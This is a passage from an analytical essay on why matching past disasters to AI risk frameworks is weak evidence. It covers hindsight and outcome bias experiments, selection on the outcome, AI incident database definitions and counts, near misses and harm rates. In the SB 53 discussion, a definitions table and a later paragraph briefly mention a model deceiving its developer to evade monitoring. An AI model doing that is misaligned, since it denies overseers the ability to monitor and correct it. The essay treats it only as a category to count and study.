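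People also misremember predictions they actually made. Before Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, these people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Fischhoff concluded that when people underestimate how surprising the past was, they put their own theories to "inordinately weak tests". This applies to case fitting. If knowing the outcome makes a disaster look foreseeable, it will look foreseeable to someone using a wrong framework as well as a right one, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

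### How the ending changes which facts seem relevant

People who code past disasters rarely estimate probabilities. They read a file, decide which facts were causes or warnings, and assign them to categories. Fischhoff's students did something similar when they rated the relevance of each fact in the account on a seven-point scale. These are some of the average ratings for the Gurkha war:

| Fact in the account | No ending given | Told the British won | Told the Gurkhas won |
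|---|---|---|---|
| British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
| It was hard even to find the enemy in the mountains | 4.39 | 5.72 | 3.72 |
| The Gurkhas were only some 12,000 strong | 6.00 | 4.44 | 5.11 |

Each average comes from only about sixteen students, so the individual figures are rough, but the ending affected the ratings in all six runs of the experiment. The officers' hard lessons presumably seemed important to students who believed the British had won because the lessons helped to explain the victory. Students whom Fischhoff told to ignore the ending thought they would have seen that the lessons were important even without knowing it.

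Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." The same is true of the 737 MAX. Somebody who knows about the crashes will stop at any line in the certification papers that mentions MCAS and faulty sensor data. Without that knowledge, a reader has to find the line among all the others, many of which describe dangers that never materialised.

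Roese and Vohs (2012) report in their research review, *Hindsight Bias*, that events look more inevitable in hindsight when people have a coherent causal story about them. They cite Robyn Dawes, who argued that people looking ahead can see that many causes might lead to many outcomes, but when looking back they focus on the one outcome that occurred and neglect the role of chance. Risk frameworks supply causal stories, so learning one could make past disasters look more foreseeable without helping anyone foresee the next.

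Coders may also pick up hindsight bias from what they read. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias in written accounts, found that more biased writers produced more distorted accounts, and that reading a distorted account can increase the reader's own bias. Most public information about AI incidents comes from news reports written after the harm, so even a coder who skips the description of the harm will read facts that a journalist selected because of it.

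### Do the findings replicate?

FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps a public record of attempts to repeat well-known studies. Its entry for Fischhoff's 1975 article, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful attempt and two failed ones.

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully replicated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants. On average, knowing the outcome raised estimates by 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated, with 608 participants, a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives an average effect of 0.40 for it.

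Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the same second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowing the outcome. The pooled effect across all comparisons was 0.12 standard deviations, with a reported 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. That interval is lopsided around 0.12 and, as printed, excludes zero, so it may contain a misprint.

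The other failure on FORRT's list is a 2024 study by Pinto. Like Seda and colleagues, Pinto looked for a link with symptoms of depression. The summaries of the two studies report the main result in almost the same words and may describe the same participants, in which case the list contains one success and one failure.

Chen and colleagues and Seda and colleagues both tried to repeat the same experiment, so the choice of task does not explain their different results. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants into five equal groups, as Fischhoff did, each group had about 86 people. A comparison between two such groups would detect a true effect of 0.60 about 97% of the time, but an effect of 0.12 only about 12% of the time. The smaller sample could therefore explain why the effect Seda and colleagues found was not significant, but not why it was so small. Differences in language, how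 carefully people read, or whether they believed the endings might explain its size, but nobody has tested these possibilities.

The wider literature falls between the two results. A 1991 meta-analysis by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham put the overall effect at a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task, and sometimes of nobody. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003) note in *Hindsight bias* that the meta-analysis also found a smaller bias among people with more experience of the task. Researchers did not preregister their studies then, so even this modest average may be too high if experiments that found no effect went unpublished.

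Hindsight bias is therefore probably real but modest on average, and it varies considerably between settings. It may not explain every good fit between a framework and a past disaster. But coders usually make yes-or-no decisions, so a modest increase in how likely something seems can change many borderline cases from no to yes.

### Judging whether somebody should have taken precautions

The experiments closest to the coding of disasters come from law. In a negligence case, a court has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care given what was known before the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city had to decide whether to employ a bridge operator through the winter, when the river was normally frozen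 and carried no traffic. Without an operator, ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood.

An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1,000,000 of damage. Participants therefore heard recorded instructions to favour hiring an operator only if they thought the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

Twenty-five participants heard a recording of a planning meeting held before the city decided whether to hire an operator. The other 51 heard a recording of a trial in which the owner of a flooded bakery was suing the city. The city had not hired an operator, and a barge and chunks of ice had blocked the river during the bridge's first winter. The same six witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both versions. Of the participants who heard the planning meeting, 24% chose to hire the operator, but 57% of those who heard the trial held the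 city liable for not having hired one.

Kamin and Rachlinski also tested a remedy. For about half of the jurors, the judge added that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently, and the defence lawyer asked them to imagine that there had been no flood. The remedy made no real difference, with 56.0% of these jurors holding the city liable, compared with 57.7% of the others.

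One weakness of the study is that the planners were planning a budget while the jurors were assigning blame, and some jurors may have wanted somebody to compensate the bakery. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that the jurors also estimated a higher probability of a flood. But many estimates fell just above or below 10%, so some participants may have reached a verdict first and picked a number to match. Another weakness is that a difference between the groups doesn't show which was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred, which would make the planners the biased group.

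Reid Hastie and colleagues found a similar result in 1999 with a case about a railway, which Matt Groebe describes in The Jury Expert. The authorities had told the company to stop running trains on a dangerous stretch of track. Of the people who did not know what happened next, 33% thought the company should stop. Of those who knew that a train had crashed and spilled toxic chemicals, 67% found the company negligent for continuing. On average, the first group estimated the probability of an accident at 0.34, and the second at 0.59.

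Professional training does not reliably prevent hindsight bias. In 2016 Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan published an experiment with 84 German judges, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. Judges who knew the outcome thought the harm was more foreseeable than those who did not, and this made them more likely to find negligence. The judges were fairly junior, with one to eight years of trial experience, and earlier studies of judges had produced mixed results. Knowing the outcome affected answers about the particular harm that had occurred but made no significant difference to answers about whether harm in general was foreseeable, though Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the two groups understood the general question differently.

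Knowing the outcome can also change how people rate a decision, even if they do not think the outcome was foreseeable. This is called outcome bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 doctors who supervise trainees in the Netherlands gave marks out of ten for how trainees handled ambiguous cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the final sentence described a good or bad outcome for the patient. The average mark was 6.26 with the good outcome and 5.25 with the bad one, where 5 was a fail. Someone coding a disaster for "inadequate oversight" is also judging other people's work after learning that it ended badly.

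### How much updating is reasonable?

An accident is evidence about how dangerous something was, so it is not always a mistake to think a disaster more likely after it has happened. Fischhoff accepts this. He imagines a judge who has seen four wars exactly like the one with the Gurkhas, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, the judge should raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory above 50%. Counting the new war with the old ones gives three victories in five, or 60%. In general, if an estimate p carries as much weight as n past cases, one more occurrence should change it to:

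new estimate = (n × p + 1) / (n + 1)

The more people already know, the less a single accident should change their minds. For the railway, a move from 0.34 to 0.59 would be reasonable only if everything people had read about the track counted for no more than about 1.6 past cases (n ≈ 1.6). That seems too little, because they had received extensive materials, including expert testimony.

The drawbridge case allows a similar check. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years. If a blockage could cause a flood only when the water was already that high, the yearly chance of a flood was at most 5 in 60, or 8.3%. Adding the year of the flood raises this to 6 in 61, or 9.8%, still below the 10% at which the city should have hired an operator. On these assumptions, the flood did not justify a verdict against the city.

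The updated figure is an estimate of how dangerous the bridge really was, but the jurors had to decide how dangerous it should have looked to the city before the flood. Roese and Vohs make the same distinction. A doctor treating a patient today should use everything a new X-ray reveals, but it is unfair to expect another doctor to have known it before anyone took the X-ray.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that learning an outcome can justify changing our view of the earlier evidence. The people involved usually had information that we lack, and since evidence points towards the truth more often than not, an accident suggests that some of this information pointed towards danger. We may also have misread the evidence we do have. Hedden imagines someone who cannot remember which of two formulas to use on some medical data. One gives a person exposed to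 a chemical a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If the person develops cancer, the first formula was probably right. Hedden does not claim that people always adjust by the right amount.

In *Finding Error* (2003), the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico accepts the first of these arguments, but only for judgements about other people. It is reasonable to infer from an accident what somebody else knew if they were well placed to know about the danger and now cannot or will not reveal everything. This describes Boeing quite well, and if the company concealed information about MCAS, the crashes are a reason to suspect that its staff knew more than the published record shows. But Sanchirico thinks it is plainly irrational to use an outcome to decide what you would have thought yourself without knowing that outcome.

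Some of the hindsight bias seen in the laboratory may also come from a sensible way of guessing. Events that occur are generally ones that people thought fairly likely, so a student guessing what uninformed people said can reasonably start from the ending. This can mislead when the ending is false, as most of Fischhoff's were. *Intentionally Biased* (Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) found that about 70% of participants in a similar task thought that using the correct answer would make their guesses more accurate. In another of its experiments, only people who had said they wanted to use the answer showed hindsight bias.

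These arguments may clear the participants of irrationality, but they don't help somebody who uses past cases to validate a framework. Even a reasonable guess that the framework would have flagged a disaster doesn't show that it would have. What people would have concluded by applying the framework to a file depends on the file, the framework and the people, not on the later disaster. An analyst can test this by asking people who don't know what happened to apply the framework to the file.

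### Remedies

Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to help. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors ignored the judge's warning, and Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warnings have had no discernible effect. Kamin and Rachlinski also cite earlier studies in which urging people to try harder and rewarding them for unbiased answers failed. A framework's developers therefore cannot correct for hindsight bias just by keeping it in mind.

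Considering alternative outcomes works better when people have to give reasons for them. In the earlier experiments that succeeded, participants had to state why something else might have happened or list facts that pointed to other outcomes. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their instruction failed because it only asked jurors to think about alternatives. Oeberst and Goeckenjan write that the technique can even eliminate the bias, though they know of no test of it with judges in negligence cases. A disaster coder could apply the technique by listing, before assigning any codes, the facts in the file that suggested the project would go well.

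Giving people a good reason to ignore information may also help. Dietvorst and Simonsohn ran a mock trial in which the main evidence was a confession that the police had recorded without a warrant. Fewer people voted guilty when the judge explained the consequences of allowing such searches. Telling coders why knowing the outcome would spoil the test may therefore work better than telling them they are biased, but nobody seems to have tried this with accident reports.

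The most direct remedy is blinding, which means keeping the outcome from the people judging. Groebe tested a partial version using the drawbridge case. When mock jurors learned the full extent of the flood damage, 95% held the city liable. When they knew that the bakery was suing but had no details of the damage, 54% did. Of the people who judged before any flood, 41% wanted an operator. Groebe concludes that withholding the details eliminated the bias, because the difference between 54% and 41% was not statistically significant. A safer conclusion is that it removed about three quarters of the gap between 95% and 41%.

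In a follow-up by Groebe, 76% of jurors who had to imagine the most severe outcome found the city liable, compared with 52% of those who imagined the most likely one. Famous disasters tend to be the most severe, so judgments based on lists of them may be especially prone to hindsight bias.

Doctors who review breast cancer screening routinely use blinding. When a woman is diagnosed with cancer after a screening scan that looked clear, reviewers have to decide whether the radiologists missed something. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, a review of this research, describes a pilot study in which some reviewers knew that cancer had followed and others read the same scans as part of their ordinary work. The reviewers who knew about the cancer classified some of the scans as positive more often.

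Later studies use several safeguards. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* included 90 scans from women without cancer so that the radiologists would not assume there was always something to find. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* had radiologists examine the earlier scan before the one that revealed the cancer, which is weaker protection because they knew that every woman had developed cancer.

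*Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* used the strictest rule against hindsight. Five radiologists first read the scans, including 110 taken before a cancer diagnosis, without knowing the outcomes. If all five thought a scan was clear, the study classified it as a true negative and did not review it again, so knowledge of the outcome could not later change it to a missed cancer. This settled 53 of the 110 cases. The radiologists reviewed the other 57 with the later images available and decided whether the cancer had been visible.

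### Would this framework have flagged it?

The same rule would work for risk frameworks. A disaster would count as flagged only if people who did not know about it flagged it. Suppose coders who know the outcomes say a framework would have flagged 18 of 20 disasters, while coders working blind from the same files flag 11. The framework's score is 11, and the difference of seven is an estimate of how much knowing the outcomes contributed. The files should also include projects that ended without a disaster, because blind coders who suspect every file ends badly may flag everything.

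A blind test of the AIGovOps Foundation's checklist receipt on the 737 MAX would give a blank checklist and the design papers from before certification to somebody who had never heard of MCAS. That person would choose which items needed a signature. A list of ten items that included MCAS would be impressive, but if the list had 600 items, the engineers would probably have signed for MCAS along with everything else.

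It would be hard to find such a person, because almost everybody in aviation knows about the crashes. Oeberst and Goeckenjan make the same point about expert witnesses, who cannot give a blind opinion on a case that has been widely reported. Changing the names may disguise an obscure case but not a famous one. Language models cannot replace blind coders either, unless their training data ended before the accident. The best-known disasters, which appear on almost every list, are therefore among the least suitable for this kind of test.

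The file itself can also reveal the outcome. If the person who compiles it knows what went wrong, they will tend to include the memo that turned out to matter and leave out the others. A fixed rule for what to include, such as every safety document from the six months before launch, would reduce this problem. For many AI incidents, the only available records are news reports written after the harm. An analyst can use these to say which category the harm belongs to, but not whether anybody using the framework would have foreseen it.

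Some records from before a disaster, such as Silicon Valley Bank's stress test and the Challenger engineers' warnings, are useful even without blinding, because hindsight could not have produced them. But an analyst who knows the outcome has still picked these warnings out of everything that worried people at the bank or at NASA, including worries that came to nothing. To judge whether the managers should have acted on them, a reader would need to see the other warnings those managers received.

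## How the choice of cases shapes the result

Managers who ignored a warning before a disaster may have done what managers everywhere do. To find out, we need to know how many organisations ignored similar warnings and came to no harm, but a list of disasters leaves those organisations out. Social scientists call this selection on the outcome, because every case was chosen for having ended in disaster. It would weaken a list of disasters as evidence even if the coders had no hindsight bias.

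### Ignored warnings in projects that ended well

Suppose one analyst studies 20 disasters and finds that managers had ignored a warning in 18 of them, and another examines 1,000 comparable projects that ended well and finds ignored warnings in 850. Ignored warnings would then be nearly as common in the successful projects (85%) as in the disasters (90%), but most readers who saw only the disasters would conclude that ignoring warnings is a strong sign of coming disaster.

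| | Ended in disaster | Ended well | Total | Share ending in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning ignored | 18 | 850 | 868 | 2.1% |
| No warning ignored | 2 | 150 | 152 | 1.3% |
| All projects | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 2.0% |

Managers ignored a warning in 90% of the projects that ended in disaster and 85% of those that ended well, a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. Learning that a project's managers ignored a warning therefore raises its estimated chance of disaster from 2.0% to 2.1%. An inspector who stopped every project with an ignored warning would stop 868 projects, 850 of which would have ended well.

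The result depends heavily on how many of the projects that ended well also ignored warnings. If only 100 had, a project with this sign would have about a 15% chance of disaster, and the sign would be very useful. If 950 had, the chance would be 1.9%, slightly lower than for projects overall. The 20 disasters are the same in all three versions, so studying them more carefully could not show which version is true.

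In the table, 2.1% of projects with an ignored warning ended in disaster, compared with 1.3% of those without one. But if the analyst misread one of the 18 disasters counted as having an ignored warning, and nobody had ignored one there, the count would fall to 17 of the 20 disasters. That is 85%, the same share as among the projects that ended well, so the difference would disappear.

### What happens when somebody adds the missing cases

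Political scientists have made this mistake when studying economic growth. Scholars who wanted to explain why some developing countries grew so fast often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over workers during their years of rapid growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped growth.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested the theory that labor repression promotes growth on a much larger group of developing countries. She scored each country's repression from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (banned or government-controlled unions, no real right to strike, or severe violence against workers), and compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Among the East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the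 variation in growth. In the larger group they accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Geddes notes that this simple comparison cannot disprove the theory, since other differences between countries might hide a real effect.

The East Asian result shows how easily researchers can select on the outcome by accident. Specialists on the region had not picked their countries for fast growth, but choosing the region amounted to choosing fast growers, because East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. An analyst of AI failures who picks only well-documented cases does something similar, since thorough documentation often exists only because a disaster led to an inquiry.

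A few comparison cases can help support a theory, but only the parts they test. The sociologist Theda Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions by a chain of causes that began with military threats from abroad. She compared these countries with others that had no revolution, such as Japan and Prussia, but only to test later links in the chain. The political scientist Barbara Geddes tested the first link in nine Latin American countries that, in her judgement, had the social structure Skocpol's theory required. She found eight serious military defeats, but a revolution followed within 20 years in only one case, Bolivia's defeat in 1935. An AI framework that traces accidents from commercial pressure to weak review to a bad release would need comparison cases for each step.

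Geddes thinks scholars can still study successes or revolutions on their own. Such studies are good at revealing how something came about and at suggesting causes that nobody had considered, but she argues that they cannot test the theories they suggest. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, warns that the bias matters even to researchers who do not care whether their findings apply elsewhere. For example, an analyst who says that commercial pressure caused a single crash is comparing it with a situation without that pressure, in which the crash would probably not have happened.

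### Studying only the survivors

People who study successful companies make the opposite error. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that we mostly observe organisations that survived, and that risky practices can look good among survivors even if they don't affect performance overall.

In a hypothetical market, 100 cautious companies each earn $5 million a year. Of 100 bold companies, half earn $20 million each and half lose $10 million each and close. Both groups average $5 million. But anyone who looks only at the companies still in business will find that the bold ones earn four times as much, and may conclude that boldness raises earnings. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) on Denrell's research extends the argument to careers, suggesting that ambitious managers who copy the people at the top may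 be copying risks that kept others from being promoted.

A framework can contain both errors if its developers take warning signs only from disasters and recommended practices only from admired companies. A release process copied from a leading AI developer may be excellent, or several failed companies may have used the same process.

### How an AI harm becomes a case

In AI, selection starts before anybody writes a framework. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of filters between a harm and a public database. The harm has to occur in a form that somebody can detect, somebody has to recognise that AI was involved, and a record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The report then has to enter the database, and the event has to meet the database's definition of an incident. A framework's developers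 add another filter when they choose which cases to use as examples.

Small differences at each filter compound into large ones. If dramatic and slow harms were equally common, but a dramatic harm were twice as likely to pass each of six filters, the database would contain 64 dramatic harms for every slow one.

If a US chatbot gives a shocking answer that spreads on social media, the case has a good chance of passing every filter. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone naming the problem.

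The filters can also create false patterns among the cases that get through. A trivial chatbot error may make the news if a famous company built the chatbot, while an unknown company's chatbot may make the news only if it hurts someone. In a collection of news reports, unknown companies' products would then appear to cause more serious harm, even if they were no more dangerous.

### What counts as an incident

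In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. According to the slides for the AI Incident Database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), the database's founders chose the word "incident" after rejecting "accidents" and "failures" because those words do not cover intended harm, and "hazards" and "vulnerabilities" because they are "not event-y".

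The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD differ mainly on whether harm that almost happened counts as an incident. The AIID's current rules, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, include both alleged harm and "near harm" to people, property or the environment if an AI system played a meaningful part. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard".

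*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the narrower terms used in two laws. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, a "critical safety incident" covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that follow from a loss of control or from the theft of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

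Atherton and McGregor give the example of a victim who is about to send money to a scammer using a cloned voice when a bank employee steps in. On a plain reading of the four definitions, this event and two others would count as follows:

| Event | AIID | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank employee stops a voice-clone scam | Incident | Hazard | No | No |
| The scam succeeds and the victim loses money | Incident | Incident | Only if the harm is serious | No |
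| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, raising catastrophic risk, but nobody is hurt | Probably an "issue", not an incident | Hazard | No | Yes |

A framework about fraud could look comprehensive or irrelevant depending on whose incidents its developers used. Legal definitions can also change while lawmakers are still working on them. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, before legislators adopted California's definition.

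The AIID usually leaves out events in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed. For example, it counts a near harm if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. This is a reasonable way to keep the database to a manageable size, but it excludes many of the cases in which safeguards succeeded. A researcher therefore cannot use the database alone to compare safeguards that worked with safeguards that failed.

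### Why the OECD counts more in a month than the AIID in a year

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents in the AIID for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor counted 435 in January 2026 alone. Near misses cannot explain this gap, because the AIID includes them and the OECD's incident count does not.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the two collections find their cases. The OECD's monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day in many languages. Language models then sort the roughly 1,000 AI-related events found each day into incidents, hazards and everything else. For the AIID, people submit articles and human editors check them. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so a fairly small group influences what it contains.

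The OECD's total also counts some events more than once. Its software groups articles about an event for four days and is likely to treat later articles as a new event. A lawsuit filed months after an accident can therefore add another incident. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends rather than particular events.

Mengesha and colleagues searched two incident collections for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. The AIID had 12 matching entries, six of which described individual cases, so it contained more usable cases on this topic despite having far fewer entries. This was a single search, and the proportion of duplicates may be quite different for other harms.

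Both totals have risen sharply, but we can't infer from either how much more dangerous AI has become. Journalists may be reporting more of the harm that occurs, people may be using AI more, or each use may be causing more harm. The topics journalists cover also change. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage while others declined. Developers who collect examples for a framework during a wave of stories about deepfakes will need a large category for deepfakes.

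Stanford HAI reports a survey in which 8% of organisations said they had experienced AI incidents in 2025, the same share as in 2024, while the AIID's annual count rose by 55%. The two sources do not contradict each other, because the affected organisations reported more incidents each. But the difference shows that a news-based count is a poor substitute for asking companies what went wrong.

News-based collections are weakest on harms that have no single date or victim, including the slow ones that Li and colleagues mentioned. AI Incident Database editors rejected an article on how deepfakes endanger online relationships because it lacked a specific example. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of the database's incidents, warns that its scale cannot capture harms that build up across many events, such as people losing work to automation. News-based collections can also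 miss harms that have become too common to be news, such as sexual deepfakes, and those that few people would report, such as private conversations about suicide. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from online platforms for both.

A taxonomy that covers every incident in these databases has therefore been tested only on the kinds of harm that reach the news. That may be enough for a framework meant to guide a company's response to public scandals.

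### Finding comparison cases

The most direct remedy is to compare the projects that failed with similar ones that ended well. For each disaster, a researcher might pick two successful projects from the same industry and period, with similar size and technology. Coders would then look for ignored warnings in all of the projects, ideally without knowing which had failed.

Testing a framework on cases that weren't chosen for their outcomes takes a lot of work. Geddes thought a full test of Skocpol's theory was nearly impossible, because someone would have to research the villages and ruling classes of many randomly chosen countries. Safety researchers also need access to private records, and a company whose product worked has little reason to share its internal emails.

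Unequal records can invalidate the comparison. After a disaster, investigators with legal powers may read every message about a project, whereas a researcher studying a successful project may see only its annual report. Suppose managers ignored warnings in 90% of both groups, and the researcher finds evidence of this in all of those failed projects but only a third of the successful ones. Ignored warnings will then appear in 90% of failures and 30% of successes, so they will seem to predict failure when they don't. To avoid this, the researcher would have to use only the kinds of document available for both groups, even if that means ignoring the best evidence about the disasters.

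Having only 20 disasters also limits what any comparison can show. In the table of 1,020 projects, the odds of disaster with an ignored warning are about 1.6 times the odds without one. If a researcher compared the 20 disasters with 40 successful projects and found the same proportions, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 0.3 to 8.7. Using all 1,000 successful projects would only narrow it to about 0.4 to 6.9. In either case, the researcher could not tell whether ignored warnings are a serious danger or no danger.

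### Near misses

Near misses provide more cases without requiring more disasters. In November 1989, a Boeing 747 trying to land at Heathrow in thick fog cleared the roof of an airport hotel by twelve feet. An investigator can learn nearly as much from this as from a crash, and can interview the crew because they survived.

They can also correct a misleading record. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, discusses the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which erupted in 1995 after being quiet since 1630. One eruption in 365 years suggests a yearly chance of about 0.3%. But the volcano had also shown serious unrest in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s, which the standard catalogue of eruptions did not list. Woo estimates the yearly chance of an eruption as:

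chance of an eruption = frequency of unrest × chance that unrest leads to an eruption

Three periods of unrest in a century give a frequency of 3% a year. If about one in three leads to an eruption, the yearly chance is about 1%, which is Woo's baseline figure. Woo made this estimate after the eruption that destroyed the island's capital, so it illustrates the method but isn't evidence that anyone would have chosen one in three beforehand.

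The main difficulty in collecting near misses for AI is getting people to report events that embarrassed them but hurt nobody. Sidhu and colleagues write that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but that no widely adopted system does this for AI. Even a complete collection of near misses would leave out projects in which nothing went wrong. Comparing near misses with disasters can therefore show what stops an emergency from becoming a catastrophe, but not what causes the emergency.

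### Harm per unit of use

Twice as many accidents may mean a technology is more dangerous or only that more people use it. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish these explanations by estimating harm and exposure (the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as miles driven) in two periods and comparing how fast each has grown. To keep the comparison consistent, the analyst first specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count, and over what period.

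US companies reported 537 qualifying crashes involving self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. The crash figures come from mandatory reports to a federal regulator, but the mileage is partly extrapolated from what Waymo, the largest operator, has announced.

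The same calculation is much less reliable for chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had 4 million conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones, so the share fell from 60% to 33%. They calculated these numbers by multiplying the number of conversations by failure rates based on figures that OpenAI had published for its own models, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way. They had no independent count of bad responses, so the estimated fall in harm per conversation simply reflects the improvement that OpenAI reported. They have only medium confidence in their conclusion, and in their simulation the probability that use rose while harm per use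 fell was 59%.

Mengesha and colleagues told the professionals they consulted that answering one question with the method takes an hour or two, so the analysis is quick where data exist. The method works least well for deliberate harm, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and nobody reports most failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake scams.

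Harm rates are also not enough to test a framework. Self-driving cars, for example, may have had fewer crashes per mile because of better software, easier routes or stricter safety management.

### How past events could have gone worse

Superstorm Sandy struck Boston at low tide in October 2012. If it had arrived at high tide, up to 6% of the city could have flooded. Woo argues that risk analysts should treat history as one of many ways events could have turned out, and study disasters avoided by luck as well as those that occurred.

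In a later paper, *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, Woo describes a procedure for doing this. Analysts start with a real event and look for a plausible change that would have made the loss somewhat worse, perhaps by 10%. They then look for further changes until nobody can think of another. Woo recommends doing this in a group, because people differ widely in how well they imagine disasters.

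One of Woo's examples starts with an 1833 earthquake off Sumatra, whose tsunami mostly dissipated in the open ocean. In 1999, researchers published evidence that the earthquake's magnitude may have been as high as 9.2. An analyst could then have asked what would happen if a similar earthquake struck about 1,000 kilometres further northwest. The tsunami would have hit India, Sri Lanka and Thailand, which had no warning system. This is close to what happened in December 2004, when a tsunami killed about 230,000 people.

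The example is impressive, but Woo worked out the path after the tsunami, when the outcome was already known. Woo acknowledges that there are many thousands of possible combinations of changes. An analyst in 1999 who started with the same earthquake could have imagined many disasters that have not happened, and we do not know whether this one would have stood out. In a fair test, analysts would list their scenarios in advance, and we would count how many they had to include to catch the disasters that followed.

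The method works best where scientists understand the chance events that affect the outcome. Tide tables help them estimate how often a storm will coincide with high water, but there is no comparable data on how often a bank employee will notice a cloned voice. Analysts of AI incidents would have to guess most of the probabilities. They could still find dangers that a framework misses, but a framework gains little support from handling scenarios its own developers invented.

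### Do rare catastrophes leave any choice?

Defenders of disaster lists may object that these demands are impossible to meet. Catastrophes are rare, and some of the most feared AI catastrophes have never happened, so researchers must learn what they can from the few disasters available. Many people could die before researchers had a large sample.

Rare disasters deserve close study because even one can prove that a danger is real. But their rarity is no reason to leave out successful projects, which are plentiful even if their records may be hard to obtain. In the table, 1,000 successful projects were available for comparison with 20 disasters.

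Researchers can also study the more common steps that lead to a rare event, as Woo did with volcanic unrest. A model deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring should be more common than a catastrophe that results. With good reporting, researchers could estimate how often this deception happens and whether a framework's safeguards make it less frequent. They would still have to use judgement to estimate the chance that it leads to catastrophe, which for some risks is the larger uncertainty.

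When better evidence is unavailable, people may have to act on weak evidence. A company can reasonably adopt a cheap precaution because of one bad accident elsewhere. But before dropping other safeguards, it would need much stronger evidence than a framework having accounted for 20 out of 20 past disasters.

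## Can accident theories be proved wrong?

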